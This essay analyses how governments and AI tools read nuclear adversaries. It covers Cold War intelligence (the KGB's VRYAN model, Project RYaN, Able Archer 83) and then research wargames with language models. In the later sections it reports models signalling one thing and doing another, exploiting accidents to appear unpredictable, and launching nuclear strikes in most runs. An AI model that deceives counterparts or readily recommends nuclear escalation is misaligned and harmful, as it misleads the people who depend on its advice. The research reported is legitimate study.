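The United States spent decades and enormous sums studying Soviet nuclear strategy, so the Cold War offers a test of how much outsiders can learn. In 1995 the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, finished a study comparing American assessments from 1965 to 1985 with interviews of former senior Soviet officers, analysts and weapons specialists. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study with a commentary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

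American analysts were right about some major points, including Moscow's wish to avoid nuclear war and its pursuit of superiority in weapons. But they overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of the consequences restrained Soviet leaders. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

Satellite photographs were one reason for that belief. Soviet specialists saw that American missile silos had relatively poor overhead protection and stood close to one another and to their control centre. Missiles in such silos would be hard to save from an attack, so the Soviet high command concluded that the Americans meant to strike first with them. The specialists had described the silos accurately but assumed the purpose behind their design.

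American analysts reasoned in much the same way about the growing Soviet missile force. According to the study, they took its growth as a sign of aggressive intent, but the Soviet defence industry had driven much of the build-up and had even delivered weapons the armed forces did not want. Soviet design bureaus competed to build different missiles for the same task. Analysts could have counted the new missiles perfectly without learning any of this.

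The errors ran in both directions. American officials came to think a pre-emptive Soviet strike improbable, although Soviet leaders had not ruled one out. BDM's researchers thought this mistake could have been the most dangerous in a crisis, because the United States might have provoked such a strike. Mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet generals thought like American planners, would have been more accurate here, since the American war plan also contained a pre-emptive option.

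The interviews also cast doubt on the common assumption that an army about to lose nuclear weapons near a battlefield will use them. One Soviet general said that standard procedure was to destroy the weapons with special devices and mines if NATO troops were about to overrun them. If he remembered correctly, a program that treated every NATO advance towards a Soviet nuclear depot as a trigger for nuclear use would have been wrong in at least that situation.

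That condition applies to much of the study. The interviewees were recalling events from years before, and BDM's researchers acknowledged that memory is selective. The former Soviet officials also had an obvious motive to present themselves as defensive, since they were talking to Americans as their state collapsed. They contradicted one another on important points, such as whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed a fully automatic launch system. The study's director left before finishing the report, and its Pentagon sponsor, Andrew Marshall, was not fully satisfied with it. Burr and Savranskaya infer that he doubted its argument about the defence industry.

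The finding about Soviet fear is more certain, because nearly all the interviewees agreed on it and later oral histories support it. It is much less certain how much Soviet factories contributed to the arms build-up.

### Doctrine and conduct

Some sceptics would reject reading doctrine altogether, arguing that governments write it to impress rivals and reassure citizens, and that leaders in a crisis do as they think best. The Soviet record offers good evidence for this view. Official ideology held that the Soviet Union could survive and win a nuclear war, but a 1968 Defence Ministry study showed that it could not win even by striking first. According to the interviewees, nobody in the leadership believed the official line. American software trained on Soviet publications would have overestimated Soviet leaders' confidence. It would also have missed pre-emption, which leaders kept as an option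 but never made part of official doctrine.

In the 1970s and 1980s the Pentagon developed smaller nuclear options in the hope of controlling escalation, while Soviet doctrine called for a massive reply to any nuclear use. In private, however, Soviet officers considered proportionate replies to a limited American attack, although they doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited for long. The former US defence secretary James Schlesinger thought such doubts made the American options a better deterrent, because Moscow would expect even a small strike to lead to all-out war. That may be true before a war, but once the United States had fired a small weapon, the same expectation would have given Soviet leaders a reason to launch an all-out attack in reply.

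Recent Russian conduct also fits the sceptics' view. On 27 February 2022, three days after announcing the invasion of Ukraine, Putin ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to higher readiness. A program that treated raised readiness as a strong sign of attack would have sounded an alarm. American officials took Russia's nuclear statements and unscheduled exercises that year as intimidation, and no nuclear attack followed. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) similarly describes Putin's latest threats as an attempt to bully by a leader who does not want nuclear war.

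The war in Ukraine has also tested Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use. The 2020 text allowed Russia to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if it threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. In November 2024, Putin lowered this to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, just as Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with American-made missiles, according to Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly*. The published decree contains no scale for deciding when a threat becomes critical. Ukrainian troops had entered the Kursk region in August 2024, and one Russian colonel has argued that the fighting gave Moscow grounds to consider nuclear weapons. But Putin said in May 2025 that there had been no need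 for them, according to Savenko (2026), *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия*, a Russian news article.

None of this shows that Russia broke its doctrine, because meeting a condition only "enables the possibility" of nuclear use, and the president decides. Almost any decision would be consistent with the text, which limits what anyone can predict from it.

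Published doctrine can still affect conduct because critics can hold a government to it. Podvig (2026) recounts in *The limits of nuclear threats* that the UN General Assembly voted to deplore Russia's 2022 readiness order. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began citing the conditions in their own doctrine. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the doctrine constrained what they could threaten. An analyst who knew the text could at least have noticed when a threat went beyond it.

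The text of Russia's doctrine may change, however. *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd, 2026) describes a Swedish Defence Research Agency report that found Russia may need to rethink its nuclear strategy as its security situation changes.

Even a current and honest statement of doctrine would not show how a particular leader behaves under pressure. In 1972 Soviet leaders heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that would have killed 80 million of their citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. As part of the exercise, Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

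## The Soviet computer model and the war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to work out whether the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It used a computer model to compare the two countries' strength and told its officers abroad to look for signs of war. This is the closest historical case to B's software, although much of the evidence is still secret.

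The computer model and the officers' reporting are easy to confuse because their names were almost the same. RYaN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and VRYAN adds the word for "surprise". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, uses VRYAN for both. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, uses RYaN for both and does not discuss the model separately. Calling the model VRYAN and the reporting Project RYaN is clearer.

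The Board, a panel that advises the American president on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified the Board's report in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The report is the main public source on the model.

### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed a computer model called VRYAN in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It measured what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the balance of military, economic and political power. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer.

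Military and economic specialists reportedly supplied the model's database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but had heard that they reflected the factors Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee provided secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. Such figures help explain who wins a long war between industrial powers, but are much less relevant to whether a government would start a nuclear war that might be over in a day.

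The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought their country would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but they wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. Below the critical level of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

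None of this measured what American leaders intended. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became clearly superior, and they built the model to show when that point was near. They therefore treated a comparison of strength as a measure of danger. Anything that made the United States stronger lowered the Soviet score, so in principle even an American economic boom could have helped to set off a warning of nuclear war. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by an eighth, the score would have dropped from 45 to 40.

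The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which is evidence against the assumed link between superiority and attack. But as far as the Board's description shows, the model had no way to use such evidence to revise the assumption. The assumption was the reason for building the model, and better data on Soviet currency reserves would not have tested it.

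Soviet doctrine made a low score more dangerous. Soviet military writers held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. In Soviet exercises, a war in Europe usually turned nuclear when Soviet forces pre-empted a large NATO strike that they believed was imminent. A Soviet leader who accepted both the model's premise and this doctrine could have reasoned that a low score made an American attack likely, and that the best response was to strike first. The doctrine may also have made the premise easier to believe, because Soviet generals who saw great advantages in striking first might well have expected American generals to see them too.

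The model may have been right about the balance. American intelligence later ran simulations that approximated the model, and they suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime objectives. Most Soviet missile submarines were in port at any time, and no bombers were ready on the runway. Even so, the KGB may have misjudged what the United States would do about this weakness.

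The most alarming claim in the Board's report is that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors blacked out the words around this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it or how reliable that person was. The Board found no sign that the model was tied to any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on its results. It could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. It suspected that a numerical score appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but that is a guess based on their education.

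### The checklist of war signs

Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, launched Project RYaN at a conference of senior officers in May 1981 and became Soviet leader in November 1982. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to monitor blood banks, find out where officials would shelter, and watch the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

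*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents files from the Stasi, the East German security service, which worked with the KGB on the project. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators under five headings: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Some were obvious, such as unusual maintenance of nuclear missiles. Others included a full car park at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, and museums closing so that staff could move the exhibits to safety. The East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292, or 77 per cent, though some better than others.

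Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, points out that some of these indicators mirrored how the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would itself have prepared for war, for example by stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle. He suspects that the KGB drew on its memories of the German invasion in 1941, which took months to prepare. By the 1980s, a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without any of these preparations. The indicators could therefore have given false reassurance, or contributed to a false alarm if farmers slaughtered cattle because feed was expensive.

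Nate Jones, a historian of the period, thinks the full catalogue looks more sensible than earlier, shortened versions did. For example, officers using it identified the two aircraft from which an American president would have directed a nuclear war. But after detecting these aircraft, the officers still had to judge what it meant if one took off.

The KGB and the Stasi had good sources at NATO headquarters and knew that the alliance had designed its "crisis management" system to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack. They concluded that NATO could also use the system to prepare an attack. This was possible, but their conclusion meant that even accurate knowledge of a defensive system could not reassure them.

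The files show no weights for the indicators and no number of positive signs that would have triggered a warning. In this respect the checklist was very different from the computer model:

| | VRYAN | Project RYaN |
|---|---|---|
| What it assessed | Soviet power relative to American power | Signs that NATO was preparing to attack |
| Inputs | 40,000 weighted elements | Officers' reports, eventually on 292 indicators |
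| Result | One score, with danger levels | Separate reports, with no known weights or threshold |
| State in late 1983 | In use since 1979, according to the Board | Still under development, according to Miles |

It is unclear how far the two were connected. The Board wrote that officers' reports ended up in "the data base", but did not make clear whether it meant the model's database. The Stasi files show that the KGB wanted computers to analyse the indicators and had trouble with the software. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, noted that Soviet computer projects tended not to be finished.

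### Reports that confirmed themselves

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called Project RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow asked its officers for alarming information, they supplied it, and Moscow became alarmed and asked for more.

None of the London officers who worked mainly on the project believed that an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong, and suspected that their own office had contributed to the error by sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. They kept reporting anyway. In March 1984 the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. Its source was a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after listening to a BBC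 report.

The office also passed on a story about a local blood drive, because blood drives were on the list. Headquarters singled out the report for praise. But blood drives are common in peacetime, and the office would have reported this one whether or not NATO was preparing for war. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the report should have barely changed Moscow's estimate of the probability of an attack.

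KGB reports did not normally name their sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a spy's information from a newspaper article. The reports also left out the officers' doubts. The officer who wrote each message could have explained that it meant very little, but Moscow had asked for evidence of war preparations and had not asked whether the officers found it convincing. Moscow's requests and the officers' reports could have reinforced each other in this way without a computer.

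It also outlasted the fear that had started it. The Stasi files contain monthly KGB summaries up to April 1989. One from September 1987, a report on signs of a "Sudden Nuclear Missile Attack", discusses the elimination of nuclear missiles.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise decisions and messages with few or no troops in the field. The staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons at the end of an imaginary war that the Soviet Union had started.

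Relations were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in West Germany within weeks. Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Their actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

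NATO ran the exercise every year, but in 1983 the staff tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved imaginary forces through several stages of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert. Another change, according to the Board, was that some American aircraft practised taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. In the Board's account, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Some units stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told its KGB offices in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases. Gordievsky remembered a telegram suggesting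 that the countdown to a first strike might have begun, but historians have not found that telegram.

The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union, though it found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge". It noted that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. Later writers went further and described Able Archer as one of the moments when the world came closest to nuclear war.

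Miles argues that they were wrong. Using archives from several former Warsaw Pact states, he finds that Project RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "central and fundamental decisions" about the project were still to come. The KGB and its allies had not agreed which indicators to use. The East Germans did not begin systematic reporting until 1985.

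Eastern European officers who followed Able Archer were calm. An East German military report set out much of the script in advance and explained that the move to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. A member of the Soviet General Staff later said that his side monitored the signals on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. These officers had good information about what the other side meant by its actions, which B's software lacked.

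Miles also finds no trace of the exercise in the Politburo's discussions. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and dealt mostly with domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. He adds that the General Staff readily accepted Petrov's judgment in September that the warning of American missiles was false, which would be odd if its officers had been expecting an attack.

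Some of his evidence is weaker. He dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, just when the exercise staff began simulating the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a real strike would hardly have relaxed then. But the Board found only that the alert had ended by 11 November, and the argument fails if it lasted until that date.

Retired officers' denials should also be treated with caution. In 1991 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, formerly one of the most senior Soviet commanders, dismissed Gordievsky's account and said that nobody had considered war imminent. Yet the Board cites a report that in 1984 Akhromeyev called war "imminent" and compared the situation to the weeks before the German invasion. The report's source is blacked out, so either statement could be the misleading one.

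Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's conclusion and warns against using American files alone to work out what Soviet leaders thought. He also doubts that Able Archer was much of a test, because Soviet officers had watched similar exercises every year and their calm in 1983 does not show how they would have reacted to something unfamiliar. He thinks Petrov's false alarm may reveal more about the stability of the period than Able Archer does.

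Miles makes the stronger case, that the exercise did not nearly cause a war, but his evidence does not rule out a more general, long-running fear. The Board concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed the United States was seeking decisive superiority that might lead it to launch a sudden nuclear attack. They could have believed this for years without expecting an attack in any particular week. Andropov seems to have been unsure. In May 1981 he told KGB officers that an American first strike was possible. In private that year, he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war", and wanted enough superiority to force a checkmate without fighting. He added, "Maybe I am wrong."

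### How American analysts misread the fear

American intelligence agencies made a different mistake. In two estimates for senior officials, issued in May and August 1984, they concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". In the first, they dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant mainly to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad.

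Some of the reasoning was poor. The May estimate cited the alert of only selected air units during Able Archer as clear proof that Moscow did not expect an attack. Intelligence officials later told the Board that the Soviet Union might have been raising its readiness carefully to avoid provoking the United States. Analysts had also assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. They expected a frightened Soviet Union to put all its forces on alert, although they had not seen it do so since the Second World War.

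The estimate acknowledged that little was known about Soviet leaders' state of mind and that it had not been possible to study in detail how Moscow had assessed recent NATO exercises. Yet it stated its main conclusion with great confidence. Deep in the text, it conceded that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack, perhaps because they were mirror-imaging, projecting their own doctrine of surprise and striking first onto the United States.

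The Board thought that the American side, too, was prone to assuming that its adversary thought as it did. It warned that analysts who look for a single strong conclusion are prone to this error, and it wanted them to weigh rival readings instead. Americans knew that their government was not going to start a nuclear war, and they found it hard to imagine that Soviet leaders did not know this too. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, told the Board that he had doubted the Soviet fear could be real because he knew how preposterous it was. Reagan took the fear more seriously. When the CIA director sent him a list of unusual Soviet preparations in June 1984, Reagan called them "really scary".

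Miles thinks the 1984 estimates were essentially right. They were probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack at any moment, but American analysts treated this as a reason to dismiss the longer-term fear too. By 1988 American analysts had accepted that Project RYaN grew out of "high-level political concern", but they said so in an annex that few policymakers could read.

During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their readiness. He recommended that American forces not raise theirs. An American alert in the middle of a nuclear exercise would have looked to Soviet officers like what Moscow had told them to watch for. Perroots came to believe that the two sides had narrowly avoided war. In January 1989, as he retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote a letter complaining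 that his colleagues had never taken the episode seriously enough. The letter led to the Board's investigation.

The Board called Perroots's decision not to raise the alarm "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear a first strike, and American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise. Better detection might have made things worse, because if satellites and software had shown him every alerted unit within an hour, but nobody had offered a defensive explanation, he would have had a stronger case for raising the alarm. His choice would have left American aircraft exposed if the Soviet Union had been about to attack, so it is not a safe rule for every crisis.

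### The computer's part in the fear

VRYAN shows that a nuclear-armed state built a doubtful theory about its adversary into software and sent the results to its leaders. The evidence that the software made those leaders more afraid is much weaker. They had other reasons for fear, including their memories of 1941, the weakness of their own forces and the new American missiles. Soviet officials were already complaining of a more aggressive American policy in the late 1970s, when the model was new. American analysts wrote in 1988 only that the model's results were possibly a factor in the KGB's sense of urgency.

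The timing also counts against a strong effect. The only dated score in the Board's report is the 45 from 1984, close to the critical level. According to the Board, the KGB's sense of urgency was fading by the middle of that year, and in November the Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks. If the score had governed Soviet policy, its leaders should have been growing more alarmed. The Board suggests they calmed down partly because the attack they had expected for more than two years had not come, but nothing in the description of the model suggests that the absence of an attack would have raised the score.

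Fischer disputes part of this chronology because the Stasi files show Project RYaN expanding in 1984, with a new division of 300 posts. Both accounts could be right, since a bureaucracy can keep growing after its leaders lose interest in the danger it was set up to detect.

The case offers some support for relying on human control, because Soviet leaders apparently never tied the model to their war plans, and experienced officers distrusted the new computer methods. But human control was much less effective in London, where officers knew that their reports were misleading and sent them anyway. A program that searched newspapers for blood drives would have reported faster than those officers, but using officers instead of a program would not, by itself, have made the reports more accurate.

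VRYAN is also a poor guide to how current AI would behave. Specialists selected its elements and set its danger levels, whereas a language model learns its assumptions from huge amounts of text, and nobody writes them down as a list. Historians would need the monthly reports and a record of what the Politburo did after reading them to find out whether VRYAN changed any decisions, but the KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers.

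## What experiments show about how language models read opponents

Since nobody writes down a language model's assumptions, researchers have to infer them from what it does in simulated crises.

Most of these experiments record what a model chooses to do, which is a poor guide to how it interprets an opponent. Suppose B asks a model how to respond to A's forty missing launchers, and the model recommends putting the bombers on alert. The model may have read the missing launchers as a sign that A was about to attack, or as a bluff that A would abandon at a show of strength. Since either reading could lead to the same advice, the advice would not show B's staff whether the model had read A's doctrine correctly.

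### Two early wargames

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run invented countries in a simulated conflict. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The game had two moves, 21 possible actions and no nuclear option. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they took also depended on whether the researchers asked for a full discussion between the players or just the team's decision.

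The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and personal preferences of the players they were simulating. These players were members of a team, although later writers have described the result as a failure to distinguish between opponents. The result is still a warning for tools like the CIA's virtual foreign leaders. If a model makes much the same moves whether its instructions describe a cautious general or a reckless one, its version of a foreign president may reflect the model's own tendencies more than the president's.

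### A nuclear crisis between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came much closer to measuring how models read opponents. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. After that, it chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

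The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 and used these numbers to measure how far each forecast missed:

| Model | Average error | Average tendency | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
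| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, so a government relying on it would have run more risk of false reassurance. Gemini tended to predict more aggression than its opponents showed, which would have made false alarms more likely.

The scores make the forecasts look more useful for warning than they were. On Payne's scale, large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that predicted an exercise when the opponent invaded would have been within 50 points. But a limited nuclear strike and a nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland are 125 points apart. The averages therefore depend heavily on the nuclear moves and are a poor measure of whether a model can tell an exercise from an attack.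 Payne's accuracy table also lacks a comparison with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

### When the opponent changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and that whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight.

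GPT-5.2's opponents had often noticed its restraint and relied on it. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's major cities with nuclear weapons and won the game.

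In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it signalled. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and a simulated accident escalated them to all-out nuclear war.

These forecasts failed the way a count of A's peaceful dispersals might. GPT-5.2's earlier moves were good evidence of how it behaved when another turn would follow, but not of how it would behave on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, some describing a threat to the state's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

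Opponents also missed a pattern in Claude's public signals. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Its actions in the middle of the scale, which included nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time. Each opponent could see Claude's last five signals and actions side by side, but according to Payne none adapted. An analyst in their position could have learned to treat Claude's signals as the least it would do.

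Much of the attention to experiments like this goes to the models' own choices. In this one, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The rules partly explain these choices, because a side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent. A model could therefore have understood its rival perfectly and still escalated to win.

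### How models interpreted accidents

Payne included accidents to test whether a model could recognise unintended escalation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, while its opponent saw a move that went further than that side had signalled.

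Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none explicitly said that a move had been unintended. Some tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

Payne reports that models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression, and compares this to the human habit of attributing other people's behaviour to their character and overlooking their circumstances. After an accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having a "consistent escalation bias". Payne supports this with a few quotations but gives no count of how often models considered that a move might be an accident.

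In this game, it was often reasonable to assume that an opponent had escalated on purpose. Payne's percentages imply that models went at least 50 points beyond their signals about 105 times. Even if that total includes all 46 accidents, more than half of the jumps were deliberate. But accidents could have made up as much as 44 per cent of the jumps, so it would be a mistake to rule them out.

The simulation also encouraged the hostile interpretation. It kept a list of the occasions when an opponent had gone far beyond its signal with a nuclear-level action, and showed this to the model under the heading "Betrayal Memory (significant past deceptions)". As Payne describes the system, the list would have included large accidents as well as deliberate moves, so the model would have seen an accident labelled as a deception.

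### Projection and the briefing

A model that assumes every rival reasons as it does is mirror-imaging. Payne found this only occasionally, and the main examples come from GPT-5.2. When Claude repeatedly took actions that went beyond its signals, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not predict how its moves would look or could not control them. Claude was doing it deliberately. In another game, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be overestimating how much its nuclear signals would constrain others, but those signals were the start of a planned escalation.

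Payne argues that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency and restraint, could not imagine an opponent choosing differently. The quotations fit that explanation but don't show how often this happened. GPT-5.2 could also have judged Claude incompetent without assuming that Claude shared its values.

A different weakness is easier to see in the transcripts, where models repeated descriptions of their opponents that they had been given in advance. Before each game, Payne gave both players an intelligence assessment of the other side. The one given to Alpha described Beta's leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and having a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Three turns into one game, GPT-5.2 attributed the same three traits to Gemini, including "dangerously high risk tolerance". The assessment given to Beta described Alpha's leader as young and inexperienced, and Claude later attributed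 GPT-5.2's behaviour to its "young, inexperienced leadership".

Payne presents the models' views of one another as emerging from play, and some clearly did, since the models cited particular moves. But in these two cases, the models were at least partly repeating what they had read. If B's staff gave a model their own briefing on A, it could reword their judgment and they could mistake the result for a second opinion.

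The briefings also gave each side a doctrine. Alpha followed "flexible response", which leaves room for limited moves, and Beta threatened "massive retaliation". But Payne never changed a side's doctrine while keeping its leader, forces and description of the enemy the same, so the results cannot show whether a model would have interpreted the same move differently under another doctrine.

### English and Japanese

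The language a model works in may also influence its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent varied how badly the country needed to launch and ran each combination 30 times.

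When the country was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When launching was the only way to win, the language made little difference, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in most runs regardless of language. Switching from English to another language did not always reduce launches. In the comfortable-win scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run.

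Touchent then separated the language of the instructions from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same scenario:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **English instructions** | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| **Japanese instructions** | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in clearly affected its launch rate more than the language of its instructions did. But ordering it to reason in a particular language also had a large effect. The model launched in 40 per cent of English runs without such an order, and in 93 per cent when ordered to reason in English. When it was given English instructions and reasoned in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs, which is much lower than 93 per cent but almost the same as its ordinary rate in English.

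Moral language in the written reasoning may help explain the difference. Although the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics, Claude Sonnet used moral terms in 80 per cent of its Japanese responses in this scenario and 43 per cent of its English ones. It recommended launching in only one of the 13 English responses with such terms, compared with 11 of the 17 without them. Touchent chose the list of terms after looking at the responses and does not claim that the words caused the decisions.

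This test did not require a model to interpret its opponent. The opponent's moves followed a fixed script, and its intentions did not affect the best move. The result matters for B because it shows that the same facts can lead a model to different considerations in different languages. If B's staff asked a model about *sderzhivanie* in English and in Russian, they might get different accounts of Russian doctrine, though Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese.

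### English and Turkish

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) compared how language models conduct diplomacy in English and Turkish. Six models played the parties to an invented maritime dispute based on the one between Greece and Turkey in the eastern Mediterranean. They played ten five-round games in each language. Another model, GPT-4o, scored 586 of their public statements from 0 to 1 for coercive language and for willingness to make concessions.

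In Turkish, Llama-4's average score for coercive language rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.87 to 0.76. The score for GPT-4o, which also took part as a player, hardly changed.

With six models and two scores, Mehmetcik made 12 comparisons, and some could have looked significant by chance. Mehmetcik reports that the three changes in coercive language just described survived a standard correction for this, but the printed figures clearly support only Llama-4's. The correction ranks the results by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if language had no effect, and checks each against its own limit. When one result fails, all those ranked below it fail too. Llama-4's p-value of 0.002 is below the limit for the strongest result, 0.0042. Gemini's is 0.005, slightly above the next limit of 0.0045, so DeepSeek's,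 at 0.006, also fails.

The effect may not come from language alone. Llama-4 always played the country modelled on Greece, so Turkish writing about Greece might explain its harsher tone. The Turkish briefing also used political vocabulary, including a name for one side's maritime doctrine that resembles Turkey's real "Blue Homeland". No human checked whether GPT-4o scored Turkish and English statements by the same standard.

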